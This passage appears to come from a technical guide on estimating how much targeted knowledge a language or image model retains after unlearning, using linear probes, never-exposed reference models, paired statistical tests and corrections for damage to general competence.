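A never-exposed reference model also needs to be about as competent as the tested model. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers replaced the documents that the weak filter deleted with others that contained the flagged terms but had passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Without this step, the filtered model might have scored lower because it was trained on less science overall.

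### Facts that can't be worked out

The most reliable way to keep reasoning from raising a score is to test facts that can't be worked out from other facts. The invented families include 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, alongside 400 family relationships. The 48 rules of deduction apply only to the relationships, so they can't be used to deduce that the character Sloane Lee was born in 1908. But a birth year can still be partly inferred. If a model knows when her mother was born, it can rule out most of the nineteenth century, so the wrong options should be within a few years of the true one. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays avoid this problem.

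Real target material also contains arbitrary details. For the toxic chemicals, a researcher could ask for a compound's catalog number or the surname of the chemist who first made it, and take the wrong options from the same catalog or the same period. A model that was never exposed to the material should score close to 25% on such questions.

A question may still require reasoning as long as the answer itself is arbitrary. Peleg and colleagues ask how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. The model has to work out that this means Challenger, but it can only recall the answer, 73. With RMU, direct questions elicited only 4% of the 25 facts about the disaster, but adding indirect questions raised this to 80%. Where the answer is a number like 73, eliciting it is good evidence that the fact was still in the weights.

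A developer may want to remove more than arbitrary details. A model could lose every catalog number and still understand how the chemicals work. This understanding is harder to test because a model can work out some of it from general chemistry. A badly damaged model would also fail on catalog numbers without having forgotten them specifically, so the test needs catalog numbers for chemicals the developer didn't target as well.

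## Turning probe scores into an estimate of retained knowledge

To estimate how much knowledge survived unlearning, a researcher runs the same probe recipe on the same questions for the original model, the tested model and a never-exposed reference. The retained fraction places the tested model on a scale between the other two:

retained fraction = (tested − reference) / (original − reference)

A model that scores the same as the reference gets 0, and a model that scores the same as the original gets 1.

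In the invented chemistry case, suppose the probe gets 62% of 1,000 four-option questions right on the original model, 41% on the tested model and 37% on a reference model never exposed to text about the target chemicals. Measured from chance (25%), the tested model keeps 16 of the original's 37 points, or 43%. Measured from the reference, it keeps 4 of 25 points, or 16%. The reference's 12 points above chance come from wording, plausibility and general chemistry, which don't depend on reading about those chemicals.

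Under a simple assumption, the ratio is also a share of facts. Suppose that unlearning leaves a share f of the facts intact and removes the rest completely, and that on a removed fact the probe does as well as it would on the reference. The expected score is then

tested = f × original + (1 − f) × reference

and solving for f gives the retained fraction. If unlearning instead weakens every fact a little, the ratio still describes how far the score fell, but 16% no longer means that the model kept about one fact in six.

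Jeon, Jeung and colleagues use a ratio of this form for image classifiers in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024). At each layer, they estimate how much information the features carry about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. They subtract the retrained network's figure, add up the differences over all layers, and divide by the same sum for the original network. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, the ratio was 0.936 for SalUn and −0.056 for SCRUB, although the networks produced by both methods misclassified nearly every image of that class. Adding over layers avoids having to pick one. However, they estimate the information with a trained neural network, so their figures may include information that a linear probe can't extract.

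The ratio also works for scores other than multiple-choice accuracy, and different scores can give different estimates. Reisizadeh and colleagues train a decoder at each layer to write free-form answers, using part of the forgotten material, and test it on the rest. They point out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while such a decoder still recovers the answers. The decoder could learn the style of the forgotten material it trains on, so a researcher should run it on the reference too.

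A ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small. If the original model scores 40%, the reference 37% and the tested model 39%, the retained fraction is 67%, but the tested model is only 2 points above the reference. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the difference between the tested and retrained networks without dividing it. The paper excludes a dataset of handwritten digits from this comparison because probes scored above 97% on every network, leaving almost no room for a gap. It also tests networks made to forget a random 5% or 10% of the training images instead of a whole class. Probes trained to pick out the forgotten images scored about 50% on every network, including the retrained one, so both the numerator and the denominator of a ratio would be noise.

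### How certain a gap of four points is

If the researcher treats the tested and reference scores as independent samples, the standard error of the 4-point gap is

√(0.41 × 0.59/1,000 + 0.37 × 0.63/1,000) ≈ 2.2 points

The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, or about −1% to 33% as a retained fraction. It includes zero, so these scores alone don't show that the model retained anything.

But the two scores are not independent samples, because both probes answered the same questions. Easy questions tend to be easy for both, and a paired test uses this. Suppose the 1,000 questions divide as follows:

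| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model right | 300 | 110 |
| Tested model wrong | 70 | 520 |

Only the 180 questions on which the two probes disagree affect the gap, which is (110 − 70)/1,000, or 4 points. Its standard error is

√(110 + 70 − 40²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1.3 points

The interval narrows to between 1.4 and 6.6 points, or a retained fraction of 6% to 26%. Under McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, a fair coin would split 180 questions at least as unevenly as 110 to 70 less than 1% of the time. The gain in precision depends on how often the two probes agree. If they agreed no more often than chance, they would disagree on about 477 questions and the standard error would return to 2.2 points.

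The paired test treats the reference as fixed, although a different random seed would have produced a different reference. Suppose a researcher trains five references, which score 34%, 36%, 37%, 38% and 40%. The tested model scores 41%, higher than all of them, but if it were a sixth never-exposed model, it would still have a one-in-six chance of scoring highest. The researcher would need at least 19 references to reduce that chance to one in twenty. The paired test shows that the tested model differs from one particular reference, but researchers need several references to show that exposure is a likely reason.

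Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how much references vary. They taught made-up facts to nine small language models and, for each one, built reference models with the same training except for the facts to be forgotten. They scored the models' own answers by loss, not with linear probes. When they rebuilt a reference from scratch, the loss for one fact in ten shifted by more than 0.93 nats in the median model family and more than 2.92 nats in the noisiest.

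An unlearned model counted as equivalent to the reference only if it was within this noise and met other conditions. Of 820 unlearned models, 38 qualified, and 29 of those came from the noisiest family. When the smallest family's tolerance was applied to all of them, only 4 qualified. A noisy reference therefore makes it easier for an unlearned model to pass, so an auditor who reports "no significant difference from the reference" should also report the smallest difference the test could have detected.

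Fixed cutoffs have the same problem. Yang and Yeung also tried requiring every model to stay below set levels of damage, and their never-exposed reference met all the requirements in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. A rule requiring probe scores below 30% would fail the chemistry reference, even though that model has no knowledge to remove.

A probe test should also include questions with wordings that were not used in the unlearning. When Yang and Yeung compared unlearned models with the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning, some models looked adequate. On new phrasings, however, those models' loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than it would be for facts they had never learned.

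### Correcting for damage to competence

Matched untargeted questions, which reveal damage to a model's general competence, also provide a correction for it:

adjusted gap = (tested − reference on target questions) − (tested − reference on untargeted questions)

Suppose that on 1,000 matched untargeted questions the probe scores 58% on the reference and 50% on the tested model, so the tested model has lost 8 points of competence. If it lost the same 8 points on the target questions, it would have scored 49% there without the damage, and the adjusted gap is 4 + 8 = 12 points. If the original model also scores 58% on the untargeted questions, its 25-point lead over the reference needs no correction, and the retained fraction rises from 16% to 48%. The correction also raises the standard error of the gap to 3.1 points, if the four scores in the adjusted gap are independent, and the 95% interval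 for the retained fraction runs from about 24% to 72%.

This calculation assumes that unlearning did the same damage, in points, to both sets of questions. That is doubtful because the reference is 33 points above chance on the untargeted questions and only 12 above it on the target questions, so there is less competence to lose on the target questions. An alternative assumption is that damage removes the same share of accuracy above chance on both sets. The tested model kept 25 of 33 points on the untargeted questions, or 76%. Dividing its 16 points above chance on the target questions by 0.76 gives 21 points, which is 9 more than the reference has, and the retained fraction is about 36%. The data don't show which assumption is better, so a careful researcher would report 16%, 36% and 48% together.

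Damage can also depend on the subject, as it did in the tests on the Challenger disaster. Untargeted questions about a distant subject will understate the damage near the target, so the adjusted gap will be too small. If the developer meant to remove some of the untargeted facts, part of the 8-point loss is intended forgetting, so the adjusted gap will be too large.

Yong and colleagues' probe scores for image classifiers show what the correction can do and how it fails. Each percentage below is a retained fraction for airplanes, calculated from their scores. The last column uses the other nine classes as the untargeted questions.

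| Method | Measured from chance (10%) | Measured from the retrained network | With the competence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Boundary Shrink | 45% | 8% | 33% |
| SSD | 68% | 47% | 49% |
| POUR-P | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| UNSIR | 50% | 17% | 157% |

For SCRUB, SSD and POUR-P, which left the other classes nearly intact, the correction changes little. Boundary Shrink lowered the probe's score on the other classes by 13 points, and adding these back quadruples the estimate. UNSIR lowered it by 74 points, and adding these back gives an adjusted gap of 83 points, although the original network leads the retrained one by only 53. This would mean the network retained 157% of what it learned in training, which is impossible, so the assumption of equal damage must be wrong. UNSIR probably damaged the network too much for this test to measure retention.

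### Scores below the reference

If the tested model had scored 33% in the chemistry case, 4 points below the 37% that a model that never saw the material gets, its retained fraction would be −16%. The lower score would mean that the tested model lacks something a never-exposed model has, such as some general chemistry or a hidden state that a probe can decode, and not that it forgot the material more thoroughly.

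Yu and colleagues found several negative gaps, mostly in damaged networks. On CIFAR-10, a probe scored 13 points lower on the UNSIR network than on the retrained one, but the UNSIR network classified only 23.3% of the remaining images correctly, against 89.7% for the retrained network. When they applied another method, Boundary Unlearning, for longer, the probe's lead over the retrained network shrank from 4.4 points after one pass through the data to 0.6 after twenty, but the unlearned network's accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 79.2% to 21.8%. A model's probe score can therefore match the reference because the model is damaged, so a retained fraction of exactly 0 needs the same check on untargeted questions as a negative one.

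Negative values can also have causes other than damage. Jeon and colleagues, who call such values "over-unlearning", got −0.871 in one case after only training a network further on the remaining classes of CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on those classes stayed high. Both that network and the retrained one started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a large image collection that includes many everyday objects. The retrained network may therefore have learned something about the forgotten class before the experiment began, which would make it a poor zero point.

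A researcher should report negative fractions unchanged. If a paper averages several models and replaces each negative value with 0, random variation around the reference will look like retained knowledge. The competence correction can also make a negative fraction positive. With the same 8-point loss on untargeted questions, the model that scored 33% has an adjusted gap of −4 + 8 = 4 points, so it may still retain some of the chemistry.

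### Questions that only the exposed model answers

A researcher can analyze only the questions that the original gets right and the reference gets wrong. An average over all 1,000 questions includes many that provide no evidence of exposure, because the reference also gets them right or because the original never knew the answer. In the chemistry case, the original gets 620 questions right and the reference 370. If both get the same 320 right, the original alone gets 300 right.

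Suppose the tested model answers 32% of these 300 questions correctly. We can't conclude that it retained 32% of the knowledge, because the selection favored lucky guesses by the original and unlucky ones by the reference. If both probes only guessed, the original would be right and the reference wrong on 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, of questions, which is about 188 in a set of 1,000. A tested model with no knowledge would still answer a quarter of those correctly.

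To guard against this, the researcher selects the questions with one set of measurements and scores them with another:

1. Choose the questions that the original answers and the reference doesn't, without looking at the tested model's results.
2. Reword these questions and shuffle their options.
3. Score the original and tested models on the new versions, along with a second reference trained with a different seed.
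4. Calculate the retained fraction from these new scores.

If the new scores are 82% for the original, 22% for the second reference and 32% for the tested model, the retained fraction is 10/60, or 17%, close to the 16% from the full set. The original's drop from 100% to 82%, and the rise from 0% for the first reference to 22% for the second, show how much luck affected the selection of questions. The 10-point gap between the tested model and the second reference is also easier to detect than the 4-point gap on all 1,000 questions. Treating the samples as independent, it is 2.8 standard errors above zero on these 300 questions, compared with 1.8 for the gap on the full set.

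Using several references reduces the number of questions that qualify by chance. If the researcher requires all five references to get a question wrong, 0.25 × 0.75⁵ of the questions would qualify through guessing alone, or 59 in 1,000, compared with 188 in 1,000 for a single reference. This requirement would also drop some real facts that one of the references happened to guess, leaving fewer useful questions.

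This analysis can show which facts remain. A retained fraction of 16% could mean that the model kept faint traces of its knowledge about every chemical, or that it kept everything about two of them and nothing about the rest. For a developer who wants to prevent misuse, complete knowledge of two chemicals may be much worse. The researcher can check which is true by grouping the questions by chemical, although with only a few questions per chemical, some groups will stand out by chance.

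### Information beyond the reference

Subtracting the reference model's probe score from the tested model's can mislead if the two models contain different knowledge. Suppose the tested model retains many catalog numbers that were absent from the reference's training data, but has lost some general chemistry that the reference has. The two could score the same, so the difference would be zero even though the tested model retained many catalog numbers.

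Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a way to measure what a hidden state adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state joined into one longer list of numbers. Their measure is the difference in performance between the two:

I(h → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h)

Y is the label, B is the baseline and h is the hidden state. H is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any probe of the chosen kind can reach with the given inputs. Researchers estimate it from a trained probe's loss on test items. Hewitt and colleagues give the first probe zeros in place of h. The second probe already has B, so h gets credit for what it adds without having to repeat anything in B.

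They tested the method on parts of speech, using word vectors that ignore context as the baseline. On ELMo, ordinary subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits more than the baseline and the second layer 0.16. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer had lost some of the information in the word vectors, which lowered its score under subtraction. On RoBERTa, a later language model, information about parts of speech that wasn't in the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

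For a retention test, a researcher could use the never-exposed reference's hidden state as B and the tested model's hidden state as h, both taken from the same question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a probe on the reference's hidden state alone has a loss of 1.70 bits per question, against 2 bits for guessing. Adding the tested model's hidden state lowers the loss to 1.62 bits, a gain of 0.08, while adding the original model's instead lowers it to 1.20, a gain of 0.50. The retained fraction is 0.08/0.50, or 16%. If unlearning had erased general chemistry from the tested model, the probe could still get it from the reference, so that damage would no longer hide the catalog numbers. This method can't help if the damage scrambled the hidden states so badly that no linear probe can read the catalog numbers from them.

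Using two models' hidden states doubles the number of probe inputs, to 8,192 for a model the size of Llama 2 7B, so the probe overfits more easily. On a small test, adding h can even raise the loss. Two never-exposed models trained with different seeds will also represent general chemistry somewhat differently, so a probe can do better with both than with one. To measure this, the researcher adds a second reference's hidden state instead of the tested model's. If that lowers the loss by 0.03 bits, subtracting this amount leaves a contribution of 0.05 bits from the tested model and 0.47 from the original, and the retained fraction falls to 11%.

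### When no unexposed model exists

For most large models, nobody has trained a comparable version without the target material, so researchers have to use a substitute reference. The retained fraction falls as the reference score rises, as long as the tested model scores below the original. A substitute that scores lower than the true reference therefore gives an upper bound on retention, and one that scores higher gives a lower bound.

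| Substitute | Its score compared with the true reference | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Too low, if a never-exposed model can answer some questions | Upper bound |
| A classifier that sees only the text | Usually too low, since it has no general knowledge | Usually an upper bound |
| A smaller or older model that never saw the material | Too low if it is less competent | Upper bound |
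| Invented facts in the same format | Too low if the real facts are partly inferable | Upper bound |
| A model whose training data still contained some of the material | Too high if it is otherwise comparable | Lower bound |
| Another unlearned model | Too high if it kept some knowledge, too low if it was damaged | Neither |

Two substitute references, one scoring below the true reference and one above it, give a range for the retained fraction. In the chemistry case, using chance as the reference gives a retained fraction of at most 43%. If a model trained on imperfectly filtered data scores 39%, using that score instead gives at least 2/23, or about 9%. Apart from sampling error, the range of 9% to 43% excludes both complete forgetting and nearly complete retention.

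Jeon and colleagues suggest that any available unlearned model can serve as the reference when there is no retrained one. This is useful for ranking methods, but a score of 0 then means only that a model matches the chosen reference, which is little help to an auditor who wants to know whether the model forgot the material.

Yang and Yeung tried to do without a reference by comparing the forgotten facts with new facts of the same kind that no model had seen. For each fact in both sets, they measured how much higher the unlearned model's loss was than that of the base model, which had learned none of the invented facts. General damage should raise the loss on both sets. If the loss rose significantly less on the forgotten facts, the model probably still held some of them. This test flagged the original model in all 45 combinations of model and seed, and passed the never-exposed reference in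 44.

Such a test can flag a model only if it uses enough questions. With four forgotten and four never-taught facts, there are 70 ways to divide eight ranks into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 unlearned models at a time, which required a p-value of 1/400 or less, so a test with four never-taught facts could not have flagged any model, however much it retained. With 16 never-taught facts, the smallest p-value was 1/4,845, and the test flagged 498 of the 820 models. Adding never-taught facts doesn't require any more training.

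The method failed on TOFU, whose invented authors resemble one another. A model retrained without the forgotten authors had a loss of only 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, because it could infer much of the answers' style. On comparable questions about untaught facts, the loss was about 8. The test flagged all 16 unlearned models for each of three seeds, and it would have flagged even a model that had forgotten perfectly.

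Yang and Yeung prove that their test shares this fault with every test that uses only measurements made without a reference. All of these measurements can be identical in two situations, even though the remaining training data let a model infer the forgotten facts in only one of them. The correct level of forgetting then differs, but the auditor has to give the same answer in both situations and must be wrong in at least one. Someone who can also examine the training data or change the model may do better.

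To find out which situation applies, they gave the base model the supporting facts in its prompt and measured its loss on the forgotten ones. If the loss was about as low as the original model's, the facts were inferable. Across 25 test models with varying amounts of supporting evidence, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference, which they could calculate from retrained references. A researcher could adapt this to probes by putting permitted chemistry in the prompt of an unexposed model. That model would probably score higher than a true reference, because using a fact in the prompt is usually easier than recalling it from the weights. The resulting estimate of retention would therefore probably be a lower bound.

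A linear probe can also detect retained knowledge that Yang and Yeung's loss-based checks missed. They created models that retained every fact but subtracted a fixed amount from the output score of each forgotten answer. In 12 of the 45 combinations, these models passed every output-based check. Lowering an output score doesn't change the hidden states that a probe uses, so a probe would score the same on such a model as on the original.

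### What each pattern of scores supports

The scores below are invented, and each assumes a test of 1,000 four-option questions. The conclusions assume that paired tests and several reference seeds have ruled out noise, except where noted in the table.

| Original | Tested | Reference | Removal control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 61% | 37% | 25% | The model retains nearly everything that the probe could read in the original (96%). |
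| 62% | 41% | 25% | 25% | The model retains about 43%. A never-exposed model can't answer these questions, so chance is the right baseline. |
| 62% | 41% | 37% | 25% | The model may retain about 16%. The gap needs a paired test, several references and a check for damage. |
| 62% | 37% | 37% | 25% | The probe finds no retained knowledge. The facts may still be in the weights in a form it can't read. |
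| 62% | 29% | 37% | 25% | Unlearning probably damaged the model or scrambled its hidden states. This isn't better forgetting. |
| 62% | 8% | 37% | 25% | The probe avoids the right answer, so information may remain. Test it on new facts. |
| 62% | 61% | 60% | 25% | A never-exposed model does almost as well, so these questions can't measure retention. Use facts that can't be inferred. |
| 27% | 26% | 26% | 25% | The probe can't read the facts even in the original. The test can't detect retention. |
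| 62% | 41% | 37% | 36% | The removal failed, or something other than the hidden states reveals the answers. Find the fault before drawing a conclusion. |
| 62% | 41% | None available | 25% | The model retains at most about 43%, and possibly nothing. |
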